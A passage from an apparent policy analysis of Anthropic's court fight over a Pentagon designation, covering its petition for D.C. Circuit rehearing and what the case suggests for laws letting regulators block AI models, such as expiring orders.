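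On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

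The dispute is an imperfect guide to how courts would treat an order blocking a model. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. A regulator that blocks a product for everyone has less claim to such freedom. But a regulator would presumably point to a dangerous ability in the model, whereas the Pentagon's complaint was mostly about trust.

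The case is better evidence of how officials behave when they can act quickly and must satisfy a legal test. They copied the test into their documents and prepared the analysis after announcing its result. A statute could make this harder by requiring someone outside the dispute to write the analysis, and by making the order expire after a few weeks unless officials publish the alternatives they considered.

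Such an expiry date may protect a company better than the right to sue. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the lawsuit. It described the damage to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and was unwilling to manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The court sped up the case but still took 200 days from the first filing to the ruling. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June lasted 18 days, so a court moving at the same pace would have ruled on its legality about six months after it ended.
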